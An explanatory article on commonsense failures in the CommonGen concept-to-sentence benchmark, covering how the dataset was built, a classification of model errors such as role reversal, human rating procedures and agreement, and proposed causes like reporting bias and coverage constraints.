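# Commonsense failures in concept-to-sentence generation

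## The task: from a set of words to a sentence about everyday life

In concept-to-sentence generation, a task in natural language processing, a program receives a few everyday words and has to write one sentence that uses all of them and describes an ordinary scene. Given the words dog, frisbee, catch and throw, a person wrote "The dog catches the frisbee when the boy throws it." BART, a language model that Facebook released in 2019, wrote "A dog throws a frisbee and a dog catches it." Both sentences are grammatical and contain all four words, but dogs don't throw frisbees. BART's sentence is a commonsense failure, meaning a grammatical sentence that describes something physically impossible, socially absurd or very unlikely in daily life.

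In *CommonGen*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2019) turned this exercise into a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing systems. The published version appeared in November 2020, and the two frisbee sentences come from an earlier draft by Lin, Shen and colleagues. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2026), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models*, say CommonGen is still the standard benchmark for the task, though they also criticize it.

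### What the sentence has to do

The input is a concept set, an unordered set of k concepts x = {c₁, c₂, …, cₖ}. Each concept is a common noun or verb, and k ranges from three to five in CommonGen. The output y is a simple grammatical sentence that uses every concept in x and describes a common scene, either a static situation or a short series of actions. Inflected forms count, so a sentence can use "throws" or "threw" for the concept "throw". The task is to learn a function f: X → Y, where X is the set of all possible concept sets and Y is the set of all such sentences.

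The order of the concepts carries no information, and Lin and colleagues checked that people ignore it. In 96.97% of the human sentences, the concepts came in a different order from the one on the writer's screen, and the two orders were almost uncorrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.031. The function in the definition returns a single sentence, but most concept sets allow many. Zhang and colleagues also study a variant in which the model has to describe several different scenes, each sensible on its own.

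The sentence has to meet four demands: coverage, grammar, plausibility and naturalness. Between them, the early models that Lin and colleagues tested on {clean, ladder, squeegee, stand, window} failed all four. Coverage means that all the concepts appear. One model left out the squeegee, describing a man "standing on a ladder and using a ladder to clean the window". Another failed at grammar with "A man on a a on on the kitchen." Plausibility is how well the scene fits everyday knowledge. A third model wrote that someone "stands on a ladder to clean the squeegee", which is grammatical but treats the tool as the thing to be cleaned. Naturalness is whether a person would phrase the sentence that way. BART described a man "with a squeegee and a ladder standing on the ledge" cleaning the window from there, which is possible but clumsily worded. A human writer wrote "The window cleaner stands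 on the ladder to clean the window with a squeegee."

A short program can check coverage but not plausibility, and full coverage is no evidence that a sentence is plausible. The experiments in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) rely on this. To obtain bad sentences on purpose, the researchers told language models to write nonsense that conflicts with common sense but still uses every required word.

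### Writing a sentence and choosing one

Most earlier tests of common sense in language models were multiple-choice. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) describes the usual format, in which the model is given a short situation (a person drops a glass) and must pick the most plausible of a few possible inferences (the glass breaks, the glass bounces). The options vary in plausibility and are rarely simply true or false. People agree more readily on the "correct" one when the difference in plausibility is large.

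Choosing a scene is easier than writing one in one respect, because the model only has to rank scenes that somebody else has written. A model that writes has to decide who throws and who catches, add a boy or a man whom the concept set doesn't mention, and put the events in a sensible order. It can get any of these wrong, and it has no list of four or five options to choose from.

Lin and colleagues made this case for a separate benchmark. Models had made significant progress on multiple-choice tests such as CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag, but in the researchers' view this did not show that a machine could produce sensible statements of its own. The frisbee sentences support this view, at least for the models of the time.

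The two skills are related. In another experiment, the team had models trained on CommonGen write a sentence for each answer option in CommonsenseQA, and gave these sentences to a second model along with the question. Sentences from the better models raised the second model's accuracy from 76.9% to as much as 78.4%, but sentences from two of the weaker models lowered it.

### Language models and ConceptNet

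A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. In their toy example, with a vocabulary of only four words, the text "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one of these words, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities and picks again, until the sentence ends. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

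Decoding is the procedure for choosing each word. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word. Sampling draws a word at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors probable words. In the same toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of "all" to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Beam search extends several unfinished sentences in parallel and keeps those with the highest total probability. Lin and colleagues used beam search for the models they compared, mostly with five sentences at a time.

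A model gets its general knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict words across an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of one task. To fine-tune T5, a Google model, for CommonGen, the team gave it the words "generate a sentence with", followed by the concepts, and trained it to produce the matching sentence. A user of a current model can type the instruction as a prompt without fine-tuning.

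ConceptNet holds knowledge in a different form, as a public list of separate facts. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes it as a graph whose nodes are words and short phrases and whose labelled links are statements about them. Each statement is a triple of a start node, a relation and an end node. "A dog has a tail" becomes (dog, HasA, tail), and "a net is used for catching fish" becomes (net, UsedFor, catching fish). There are 36 core relations, including CapableOf, AtLocation and Causes. Version 5.5 had over 21 million links and over 8 million nodes, about 1.5 million of them English.

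The graph contains less everyday knowledge than those totals suggest. About 18.1 million of the links come from Wiktionary, the online dictionary. Much of what Speer and colleagues call the character of the graph, such as facts about what a car is for, comes from Open Mind Common Sense, a crowd-sourcing project, and from online games designed to collect common knowledge. A node is also usually a word with no fixed sense, so the metal "lead" and the verb "lead" share one node. A program that looks up facts about a concept may therefore get facts about something else.

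### How CommonGen was made

Lin and colleagues used image and video captions to find sets of concepts, rather than drawing words at random. A random set such as {apple, fold, rope} may not fit any ordinary scene, and a strange sentence about it would tell us little about the model. If a caption contains three concepts, somebody has photographed or filmed a scene in which they belong together. The team gathered captions from several public collections, picked out the words that also occur in ConceptNet, and counted how many captions contained each combination of three, four or five concepts.

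Sampling by these counts alone gave a lopsided collection, so they scored each concept set x instead:

score(x) = |S(x)| × (distinct words in S(x) ÷ total words in S(x)) × ρ(x)

S(x) is the set of different captions that contain all of x. The product of the first two factors is the number of distinct words divided by the average caption length, so a hundred near-identical captions about skiers raise the score hardly more than one does. The last factor, ρ(x), is the number of all concept sets divided by the number that contain the most widespread concept in x. It is 2 if that concept occurs in half of all sets, and 100 if it occurs in one set out of a hundred. The team then sampled concept sets according to their scores.

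In the training part, the target sentences are the original captions. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote new reference sentences for the development part, used to tune systems, and the test part, used to compare them. The original captions were less suitable for these parts because their writers had seen a picture, while a model receives only the words, and because the public captions might already have been in a pretrained model's training data.

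Workers had to imagine looking at an image or video of the scene and write one simple sentence of no more than 20 words. They could add participants such as "boy". They also had to state the everyday knowledge they had used, for example that apples grow on trees and that a bag is a container. At least three workers wrote for each set. The team removed workers whose sentences left out concepts or had a very low probability under OpenAI's GPT-2 model, or whose explanations were too short. It accepted 1,492 workers and disqualified 171.

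| | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept sets | 32,651 | 993 | 1,497 |
| – with three concepts | 25,020 | 493 | 0 |
| – with four concepts | 4,240 | 250 | 747 |
| – with five concepts | 3,391 | 250 | 750 |
| Sentences | 67,389 | 4,018 | 7,644 |
| Average words per sentence | 10.54 | 11.55 | 13.28 |
| Writers of the sentences | Caption writers | Crowd workers | Crowd workers |

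That makes 35,141 concept sets. The text of the paper gives 77,449 sentences, but the rows of its table add up to 79,051. The whole difference is in the test data, for which the data card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, lists 6,042 sentences. The larger count probably includes a late round in which new workers added one more sentence per concept set.

A model fine-tuned on CommonGen is trained on easier examples than it is tested on. About three quarters of the training sets have three concepts, while none of the test sets do, and the captions are shorter than the sentences the crowd workers wrote. Zhang and colleagues also criticise the quality of the training sentences. By their count, 83% of concept sets have fewer than two references, and they found near-duplicates and incomplete sentences among the rest. Near-duplicates appear in the first few training items on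 Hugging Face, where the targets for {mountain, ski, skier} include both "Skier skis down the mountain" and "A skier is skiing down a mountain."

The crowd-written references may also be unreliable. One reference printed in the paper for {cow, horse, lasso, ride} is a fragment: "When those men ride a horse for the first time and lasso those cows." Another worker explained the knowledge behind a sentence with "Have seen it." According to the data card on Hugging Face, crowd workers write mainly for speed, and the source pictures probably over-represent situations common in the United States. "Everyday life" in CommonGen therefore means the kinds of scenes people photograph, often American ones.

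### The two abilities it was meant to test

Lin and colleagues designed the benchmark around two abilities, relational reasoning and compositional generalisation. Relational reasoning means recalling the facts that connect the concepts and fitting them together into one scene. For the frisbee set, their draft gives three such facts, none of which are in the input: dogs love to perform tricks with humans, catching a frisbee is a trick, and humans love to play this game with dogs.

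A harder set is {exercise, rope, wall, tie, wave}. One human writer described a man in a gym who exercises by waving ropes tied to a wall. The writer had to know that exercise uses energy, that waving a rope does too, and that it works better when the rope is tied to something. The writer also had to add the man and the gym. A fine-tuned GPT-2 generated a sentence about a woman tied up in a rope and "swinging a wave at a wall".

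Lin and colleagues found that in about 60% of the five-concept test sets, ConceptNet had direct links between hardly any of the ten pairs of concepts. When they allowed one intermediate concept, nearly half of the sets were almost fully connected. They took these results to mean that the test was neither trivial nor hopeless. But about 75% of the direct links were of general types such as RelatedTo and IsA, which do not specify who or what performs an action, and only 1.5% concerned the order of events.

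Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar things. The example in the paper is {pear, basket, pick, put, tree}. "Pear" never occurs in the training data, and "pick" never occurs together with "basket". The draft by Lin and colleagues lists three training examples that could help: a boy puts an apple in a bag, a girl picks an apple from a tree, and a girl takes an apple from a basket and washes it. A person can reason by analogy that pears, like apples, grow on trees, that people pick them, and that a basket can hold them as a bag would. The person can then write that a girl picks pears from a tree and puts them in her basket.

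To make models do the same, the team kept the test combinations out of the training data. About three quarters of the concept pairs in the test sets were new in the draft, while all of them are new in the final version, along with 8.97% of the single concepts. "New" here means only that they don't appear in the 32,651 training sets. Pretraining text almost certainly mentions pears, baskets and trees together, so for a pretrained model that hasn't been fine-tuned on CommonGen, the combinations are much less new than these figures suggest.

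## Recognising and labelling illogical sentences by hand

People have to read sentences and decide which ones make no sense before anyone can count a model's commonsense failures or test a program meant to detect them. Readers spot most failures at once, but they find it harder to say exactly what is wrong, to separate implausible sentences from merely clumsy ones, and to agree with each other.

### Kinds of error

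The table below is a working classification of published examples, not an established scheme. The examples come from Lin and colleagues and from three attempts to improve on their results. *KG-BART* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2020) gave a model relations from ConceptNet. *SAPPHIRE* (Feng, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) added words to the training inputs and recombined phrases from a model's first attempts. *BOOST* (Tian, Zhang and Peng, 2023) used a plausibility score to steer a model's choice of words.

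| Kind of error | Published example | What is wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role reversal | "a dog throws a frisbee" | Dogs catch frisbees and people throw them | Lin and colleagues |
| Role reversal | An employee watches a customer prepare food | The employee should prepare it | Tian and colleagues |
| Wrong object of an action | "giving massage to a table" | The massage is for the person on the table | Lin and colleagues |
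| Missing or wrong agent | "A fish is catching in a net" | There is no fisherman | Liu and colleagues |
| Wrong instrument | "A woman is cleaning a window with a ladder and a squeegee" | The ladder is for standing on | Lin and colleagues |
| Wrong place | "A lady sits in a sunglass" | Sunglasses are for wearing | Feng and colleagues |
| Breach of social convention | Builders in hats aim guns at each other while they work | Possible, but absurd on a building site | Lin and colleagues |

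A sentence can belong to more than one of these kinds. The sentence with the fish as the catcher is also a role reversal, and BART's full frisbee sentence contains no person who could throw the frisbee. It makes sense to allow two labels in such cases, because each label points to a different gap in knowledge. Wang, Zamora and colleagues (2021), in *Contextualized Scene Imagination for Generative Commonsense Reasoning*, use the frisbee example to distinguish knowing what a dog can do from working out who else the scene needs.

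Some sentences fit none of the rows in the table because each action makes sense alone and only the combination doesn't. One of the models that Feng and colleagues trained generated "A man is riding camel as he walks through the desert", but he can't ride and walk at the same time. Tian and colleagues told their raters to give the lowest score to a sentence about a man who holds a tree and sits on it.

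Clear breaches of social convention are hard to find among the published examples, perhaps because CommonGen's concept sets come from captions, which mostly describe physical scenes. A T5 model trained on CommonGen wrote the building-site sentence in the question-answering experiment, to go with the wrong answer "wear hats", so it is not an answer to a CommonGen test item. The sentence about a customer preparing food is a better example from ordinary use, since nothing physical stops a customer from cooking.

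### Errors that only look like commonsense failures

A sentence can fail the task and still describe a sensible scene. Given {stand, hold, street, umbrella}, GPT-2 left out "stand" and wrote "a umbrella", while BART wrote twice that someone was holding the umbrella. A reader can still easily picture someone in the street with an umbrella. Liu and colleagues discuss these faults alongside unreasonable relations between concepts, but the faults need separate labels: missing concept, bad grammar and repetition.

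Fragments are harder to label. Feng and colleagues found that many outputs were phrases rather than sentences. "Walking in the snow wearing a furry jacket" has no subject, but the reader can supply a person and the scene is ordinary, so the fault is grammatical. "Body of water on a raft" is also a fragment, but adding a verb wouldn't help, because the water would still be on the raft. An annotator can fix the grammar with as few changes as possible and then judge the scene. "Horse drawn in a carriage" is still unclear after this test, because it may be a garbled version of "horse-drawn carriage" or it may put the horse inside.

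Tian and colleagues told raters to ignore minor grammatical mistakes, and in their example answer they gave full marks to a misspelt sentence about a dog "palying with frisbee" in a park. They were less careful about vagueness, since a score of 2 out of 4 could mean either that a sentence had noticeable mistakes or that it was too general and needed more context. "Someone sits and listens to someone talk", which Feng and colleagues cite as a typical bland output, might therefore lose points for common sense even though nothing in it is implausible.

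### Scenes that are possible but rare

The hardest distinction to draw is between implausible and unusual sentences. For the umbrella set, Microsoft's UniLM model generated "A man stands next to an umbrella on a street." Liu and colleagues count this as an unreasonable relation between concepts, because it is "a rare scenario in daily life". That seems too strict, since cafés put large umbrellas on the pavement and people stand next to them. The sentence does fail on coverage, however, because as quoted it contains no form of "hold".

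Other researchers used different criteria. In the questionnaire for *On-the-Fly Attention Modulation for Neural Generation* (2021), raters could answer only yes or no, and "no" was for sentences that they could not understand or that described something completely impossible. The umbrella sentence would pass, but the sentence about the customer who cooks might pass too, since the scene is absurd but not impossible. In the questionnaires for *NeuroLogic A*esque Decoding* (2021) and *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023), raters choose "yes" for a realistic or plausible scenario, "somewhat" for an acceptable but awkward one, and "no" for nonsense. Raters can use "somewhat" for rare scenes, although they may also take "awkward" to refer to the wording. Because the criteria differ so much, the shares of implausible sentences in different papers are hard to compare.

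Researchers sometimes choose concept sets that make the problem worse. Tian and colleagues tested models on 993 sets taken from the false relations in CSK-PN, a collection of ConceptNet triples labelled as true or false. For example, a model had to write a sensible sentence using {statue, liberty, alive}. Alpaca, an open instruction-following model, wrote that the Statue of Liberty "became alive on a bright and sunny day". An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote that the statue "stands alive and proud". The researchers treat both as failures. ChatGPT wrote that the statue "looked alive in the glowing sunset", which is fine.

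The sentences differ in how literally one has to take "alive". Alpaca's sentence describes an event that can't happen. It would suit a children's film, but the task asks for everyday life. ChatGPT's "looked" makes clear that the statue only seems alive. The davinci sentence is borderline, because a generous reader will take it as a figure of speech. A workable approach is to tell raters in advance to read each sentence literally unless its wording signals otherwise.

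Sunglasses at night are a different kind of hard case because people do sometimes wear them. The BOOST system wrote about someone who wears them to avoid the bright lights of an approaching car. The habit is rare and perhaps unwise, but the stated reason makes the scene believable. ChatGPT instead advised against wearing sunglasses at night because they impair vision. This advice is sensible but describes no scene, so it arguably doesn't do the task as CommonGen defines it.

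These cases suggest giving rare scenes their own label and reserving "commonsense failure" for sentences that no ordinary situation would make true. For example, an ant eating a telephone would be a commonsense failure, but an ant eating a dead fly on the telephone, as in another BOOST output, would be a rare scene.

### Choosing a rating procedure

Raters can compare sentences or score them. Lin and colleagues had five graduate students compare 1,500 pairs of sentences, 15 for each concept set, to rank six models on 100 sets. They chose sets for which all six models had used every concept, so that missing words would not affect the ranking. T5 ranked first on 26.8% of the sets and BART on 26.3%, compared with 3.2% for the one model without pretraining.

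The students' agreement was 0.85 on Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, 0.85 means that two rankings put 92.5% of pairs in the same order. That is high, but the reported figure is for the final averaged rankings, and averaging smooths out disagreements about single sentences. One sentence also ranks first even if all six are nonsense, so a ranking can show that T5 is better than GPT-2, but not how often T5's sentences make sense.

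Raters need a scale with a fixed meaning. Tian and colleagues had three crowd workers rate each sentence from 1 (least sensible) to 4 (most sensible), and averaged the three scores. Asking the workers to name the word or phrase that made no sense raised agreement between raters, measured by Spearman's rank correlation, from 0.56 to 0.67. The final questionnaire required this for any score below 4.

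The paper doesn't explain why asking raters to mark the faulty words helps, but the likely reason is that a rater who must point to a fault has to read closely and can't rate a sentence low on a vague impression. The marked words also help researchers understand disagreements. If one rater marks "customer prepared their food" and another marks nothing, a researcher can see what they disagree about and usually which kind of error it is. This step adds only one question and probably brings more benefit for the effort than any other in the procedure. Still, 0.67 leaves plenty of disagreement, and it isn't comparable with the students' 0.85, which is a different statistic for a different task.

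A sentence's score on a rating scale can depend on which other sentences the raters see with it. The BOOST raters saw five sentences on the same topic together and had instructions to compare them. The outputs of the NeuroLogic A*esque method averaged 2.37 for common sense in one batch and 3.07 in a later batch, which used the same benchmark but different competing systems. Tian and colleagues warn that ratings from separate batches are not comparable, and this gap of 0.70 is larger than any difference between systems within the later batch. Anyone who adds a new model to an old study therefore has to collect ratings for the old models again.

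Agreement also depends on what the raters judge. Wang and colleagues showed students sentences along with diagrams of the relations in a scene, and asked, among other things, whether the diagrams followed common sense. Agreement was only 0.21 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance. This may be partly because nearly all the ratings were high, which can lower kappa even when raters mostly agree. But some of the students were also new to the notation, and a plain sentence is easier to judge than a diagram.

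Usually only a few people rate each sentence. BOOST and KG-BART both used three, and KG-BART's raters gave a single score from 1 to 5 for reasonableness, fluency, repetition and natural wording, so a low score doesn't show which of the four was at fault. Feng and colleagues asked about fluency and common sense separately, and the two scores sometimes moved in opposite directions. When they trained BART with an extra keyword in each input, its fluency rose from 3.92 to 4.13 out of 5, while its common sense fell from 4.06 to 3.92. A combined score would have hidden this fall, though it may be due to chance, since the sample was only 48 concept sets.

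### Plausible sentences and sentences people like

Raters who are asked which sentence is "better" don't necessarily choose the more plausible one. Tian and colleagues asked separately how sensible each sentence was and how much the rater liked it overall, both on a scale from 1 to 4. For the second question, raters could take into account anything from grammar to humor and creativity, including the commonsense score they had just given. The results for CommonGen include these averages:

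| Writer of the sentences | Common sense | Overall liking |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference writers | 3.49 | 2.99 |
| ChatGPT | 3.46 | 3.09 |
| BOOST with Alpaca, given a few examples | 3.44 | 3.28 |
| text-davinci-003 | 3.33 | 3.19 |

The human sentences ranked first for common sense and last of these four for liking. Their lead in common sense is tiny, but the 0.29 by which they trail BOOST's sentences in liking is harder to dismiss. Tian and colleagues found the references short and flat, giving "The car drove through the snow" as an example. This is unsurprising, since CommonGen's crowd workers were told to keep their sentences simple.

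Raters' judgements split even more clearly when they compared BOOST and ChatGPT directly on 100 pairs of sentences from the harder CSK-PN sets. They found ChatGPT's sentence more sensible in 53% of pairs and BOOST's in 30%, but preferred BOOST's overall in 47% and ChatGPT's in 28%, with the rest tied. One rater complained that the supposedly more sensible sentences were "unimpressive". If raters had answered only one of the two questions, the choice of question would have determined which system won.

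A much larger study also found no clear link between the two qualities. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) measured how well models' judgments of everyday statements matched those of most people. For 24 models, it compared this agreement with ratings from LMArena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. The correlation was 0.22 and not statistically significant. With so few models, the true figure could be between −0.21 and 0.57, so a moderate link remains possible, but a high preference rating is poor evidence that a model's sentences make sense.

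### How far people agree about common sense

All of these procedures assume there is a right answer for raters to find. Nguyen and colleagues tested how much common sense people actually share. They used ratings from 2,046 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who judged 4,407 short English statements from sources such as ConceptNet, news media, political emails and books of aphorisms. Each person rated 50 statements, and about 23 people rated each statement. For each one, they said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would.

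From the answers, the researchers computed a score for each statement. Let d be the share of people who agree with it. Consensus is c = 2 × |d − 0.5|, which is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. Awareness, a, is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's answer. The score is the geometric mean of the two:

m = √(c × a)

Nineteen of 22 people agreed with "Experience is imperative to run a country", so d is 0.86 and c is 0.73. Twenty-one of the 22 expected most others to agree, so a is 0.95, and m is 0.83. Consensus was much lower for "Eighty percent of success is showing up", because only 12 of 21 people agreed with it.

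To test how stable these scores were, the researchers randomly split the participants in half 1,000 times and correlated the statements' scores between the two halves. The correlation averaged 0.60, so two groups from the same population agreed only moderately on which statements are common sense. Some of the difference is due to chance, since each half had only about 11 or 12 raters per statement, but that is still three or four times as many as rated each sentence for BOOST.

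Agreement depended on the type of statement. Facts scored on average 9.38 points higher than opinions, on a scale of 100. Statements about the physical world scored higher than statements about social life, and literal statements scored higher than figures of speech. CommonGen sentences mostly describe physical scenes in literal words, so raters will probably agree about the dog and the frisbee more often than the overall figure of 0.60 suggests. They will probably agree less often than that figure suggests about whether a customer may prepare food or a statue may stand "alive and proud". These predictions are inferences, because the participants judged general claims and not scenes written by a model.

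The researchers also asked 35 language models, from Flan-T5 to GPT-5, the same questions. They scored each model by how often it agreed with the human majority and how often it predicted that majority correctly. Twenty-five models scored below the median person, and the best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people. These results don't mean that most of the models would write about dogs throwing frisbees, because a model can lose points for rejecting a popular aphorism. Claude 3 Opus rejected the one about showing up, even though it correctly predicted that most people would accept it.

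Anyone building a gold standard, meaning a set of sentences with trusted labels, should keep the individual ratings. Majority vote gives the same label to a sentence that all raters reject and one that they reject by two to one, but only the first is a safe test of a model or an automatic score. Split sentences are best kept apart as borderline cases, with a note of who the raters were. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits in which relabelling contradicted up to a quarter of the labels in commonsense benchmarks. If human raters correlate with one another at 0.67, as they did for BOOST, an automatic score that correlates with them at 0.6 is close to the level of human agreement.

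## Why models write illogical sentences

BART wrote about a dog that throws a frisbee, although its training text must have mentioned many dogs catching frisbees and very few throwing them. Researchers have proposed five main causes for such errors. Training may reward likely wording rather than likely events. The task requires the model to include words it would otherwise leave out. The combination of words may be unfamiliar, or their order in the input may mislead the model. A model may also have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it when writing. These causes can act together, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

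### Training rewards likely wording

In pretraining, a model learns to give a high probability to text that people have written. The score of a whole sentence of n words is the sum of the logarithms of its word probabilities:

log p(sentence) = log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The formula contains nothing about the world. A model learns that dogs catch frisbees only so far as people write about dogs catching frisbees.

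Writers leave out most everyday facts because readers already know them, and concentrate on what is surprising. Researchers call this reporting bias, an idea that *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) traces to a 2013 paper by Gordon and Van Durme. As a result, text contains too few likely events and too many unlikely ones compared with real life, and hardly any impossible ones. If the bias carries over to models, they should be good at telling possible events from impossible ones and worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

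Kauf and colleagues found this pattern in five models released between 2018 and 2023. They used 1,215 pairs of short English sentences. In most pairs, the two sentences contain the same words but swap the participants. A model passed if it gave the more plausible sentence the higher score, and people passed if their average rating for that sentence was higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Example pair | Contrast | Pairs | People | Average of five models |
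|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop / The laptop bought the teacher | Possible or impossible | 128 | 100% | 96% |
| The actor won the award / The actor won the battle | Typical or untypical | 395 | 99% | 89% |
| The cop is arresting the criminal / The criminal is arresting the cop | Likely or unlikely | 38 | 100% | 85% |
| The nanny tutored the boy / The boy tutored the nanny | Likely or unlikely | 129 | 95% | 78% |

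The good results on the laptop pairs may come from a fairly simple rule. "Buy" needs a living buyer, and ordinary text offers plenty of evidence for that. Kauf and colleagues suggest that models learn such restrictions more easily than they learn how likely an event is. A similar rule for "throw" would exclude "the frisbee throws the dog" but not "the dog throws the frisbee", because a dog is alive. To reject the second sentence, a model needs to know something about what dogs can do.

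The scores also depended heavily on factors unrelated to plausibility, such as how common the words were. Across pairs, a sentence's score correlated with that of its swapped version at between 0.57 and 0.95, depending on the model and the type of pair, while the correlation for people's ratings was slightly negative. A sentence made of common words therefore tends to get a high probability regardless of who does what to whom. Four of the five models gave a higher score to a tour guide chasing a lion than to a lion chasing a tour guide. Larger models did better on the likely/unlikely pairs, but the largest, with 30 billion parameters, still did much worse than people.

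Newer models have a related weakness. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested models from families such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 on sentences that differ in one word. In one example, a doctor, a patient, a guest, a medication or a stamp discovers the cure for a disease. A guest could conceivably discover a cure and a medication couldn't, but "medication" fits the topic better. On pairs like guest and medication, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half of the time. The team also followed ten Pythia models, of up to 12 billion parameters, through training. These models improved on the other comparisons but never got above chance on this one.

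This matters for CommonGen because all the concepts in a set come from one scene, so the topic doesn't indicate who does what. For example, "the dog throws the frisbee" and "the dog catches the frisbee" have the same topic.

These experiments have limits. Michaelov and colleagues deliberately set topic against possibility, used only 154 English pairs per comparison, and found that word frequency also had a strong effect. Both teams studied base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, and neither asked a model to write anything. A low score for likely events also isn't purely a defect because, as Kauf and colleagues point out, a model that could describe only ordinary events would be no good for fiction.

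Reporting bias also does not explain the errors on CommonGen very well. The fine-tuned models learned from captions, and captions state the obvious. Somebody who captions a photo of a dog with a frisbee in its mouth will write that the dog has caught a frisbee. BART was fine-tuned on such captions and still got the roles wrong.

### The requirement to use every word

A model might consider a scene very unlikely and write it anyway because the task rules out the alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives these probabilities to three sentences:

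| Sentence | Probability, per million | Uses all four concepts | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog catches a frisbee in the park. | 400 | No | Yes |
| A dog throws a frisbee and catches it. | 3 | Yes | No |
| A dog catches a frisbee after a boy throws it. | 2 | Yes | Yes |

If these were the only options, an unconstrained model would write the park sentence 98.8% of the time and the one with the throwing dog 0.7% of the time. Requiring the word "throw" rules out the park sentence. The throwing dog then has a 60% chance (3 out of 5), although none of the model's probabilities has changed. The sensible sentence with the boy comes second because it is longer and needs an extra person. Each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below one, so a short nonsensical sentence can be more probable than a longer one that makes sense. A fine-tuned model doesn't filter its sentences this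 way, but it learns from its training examples to favor sentences that contain all the concepts, which may have a similar effect.

Lin and colleagues replaced ordinary beam search with dynamic beam allocation, which reserves places among the unfinished sentences for those that already contain more of the required words. Coverage of the required words rose only slightly for T5-base (76.67% to 76.81%) and GPT-2 (79.09% to 79.51%), and it fell for T5-large (95.29% to 83.98%) and BART (97.35% to 84.78%), although one would expect the method to raise it. The paper doesn't explain the fall.

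Lin and colleagues concluded that dynamic beam allocation harmed all four models. Whether their other scores support this depends on which set of human sentences the models' outputs were compared with. One of these scores, SPICE, comes from image captioning and compares the objects, attributes and relations in two sentences. In the paper's main results, which use version 1.1 of the human sentences, GPT-2 scores 23.57 on SPICE and T5-base scores 19.87. With dynamic beam allocation, they score 26.8 and 21.3, which looks like an improvement.

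The second pair of scores probably comes from an older set of human sentences. Zhang, Bollegala and Peng (2023), in *Learning to Predict Concept Ordering for Common Sense Generation*, list different scores for the same original models, including 22.0 for T5-base, and count only 6,042 test sentences, as the data card on Hugging Face does. A fall from 22.0 to 21.3 is small, as Lin and colleagues said. Only the coverage figures are safe to compare, since they don't depend on human sentences.

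The coverage figures are weak evidence of plausibility because nobody rated the sentences from this experiment. The method also failed to enforce the required words, so its results can't show what happens when enforcement works.

The same paper has a better comparison, between two versions of the Levenshtein Transformer, a model without pretraining that builds a sentence through repeated insertions and deletions. One version is forced to include the given words. Forcing raised coverage from 63.81% to 94.51% and SPICE from 16.84 to 20.05, but BLEU-4, which counts matching runs of up to four words, fell from 12.65 to 11.26. So the sentences had more of the right content, in wording slightly less like a person's. Lin and colleagues noticed that the forced version tended to build nonsense out of common phrases while using every concept, as we would expect from the worked example. However, they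 didn't have people compare the two versions for plausibility.

The requirement to cover the given concepts can't by itself cause illogical sentences. At most, it exposes a weakness that has another cause. People cover 99.33% of the concepts and rarely write nonsense. Of the models tested, BART and T5 had the highest coverage and also ranked highest in the human evaluation.

### New combinations and larger sets

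The concept sets in CommonGen's test data consist of new pairs of concepts and are larger than most of those in its training data, so a fine-tuned model may fail because it was trained on few similar examples.

There is some evidence that models cover a smaller share of the concepts in larger sets. The development sets differ from the test sets mainly in size, since about half of them have three concepts and 96.31% of their concept pairs are also new. GPT-2 covered 85.46% of the concepts in the development sets and 79.09% in the test sets. T5-base's coverage fell by a similar amount, but BART's differed by only 0.2 points. Whether larger sets also lead to more nonsense is unknown, because Lin and colleagues didn't break their human ranking down by set size.

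Showing that novelty matters would require comparing how one model handles new and familiar pairs. CommonGen is poorly suited to this because even its development data contain only about 145 familiar pairs out of 3,926.

A fact missing from ConceptNet may still appear thousands of times in the ordinary text a language model was trained on. The scarcity of direct links between the test concepts in ConceptNet therefore doesn't show that models lack the relevant knowledge either.

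Two examples also count against novelty as a general explanation. BART's pretraining data must have included texts that mention dogs, frisbees, catching and throwing together. Employees, customers and food also appear together in many texts, yet text-davinci-003, which Tian and colleagues used without fine-tuning it on CommonGen, wrote a sentence in which the customer works in the kitchen.

### The order of the words in the input

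The order of the input concepts can change who does what in a model's sentence, even when the model is told to ignore that order. Tian and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 this instruction, but when they swapped "customer" and "employee" in the input, it wrote that an employee watched a customer prepare food. This is a single published example, so it can't show how often such errors happen.

Fine-tuned models are less sensitive to input order than this suggests. In *Revisiting Generative Commonsense Reasoning*, Zhao, Brahman and colleagues (2022) gave BART the concepts in each test set in every possible order. For 61% of the sets, at least 90% of the input orders led to sentences with the concepts in the same output order.

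The researchers thought that BART would do better if it didn't have to work out the order of the concepts itself. In their system, an ordinary fine-tuned BART writes a draft, and a program notes the order of the concepts in it. A second BART, trained on concepts listed in the order they appear in the target sentence, then receives the concepts in the draft's order and writes the final sentence.

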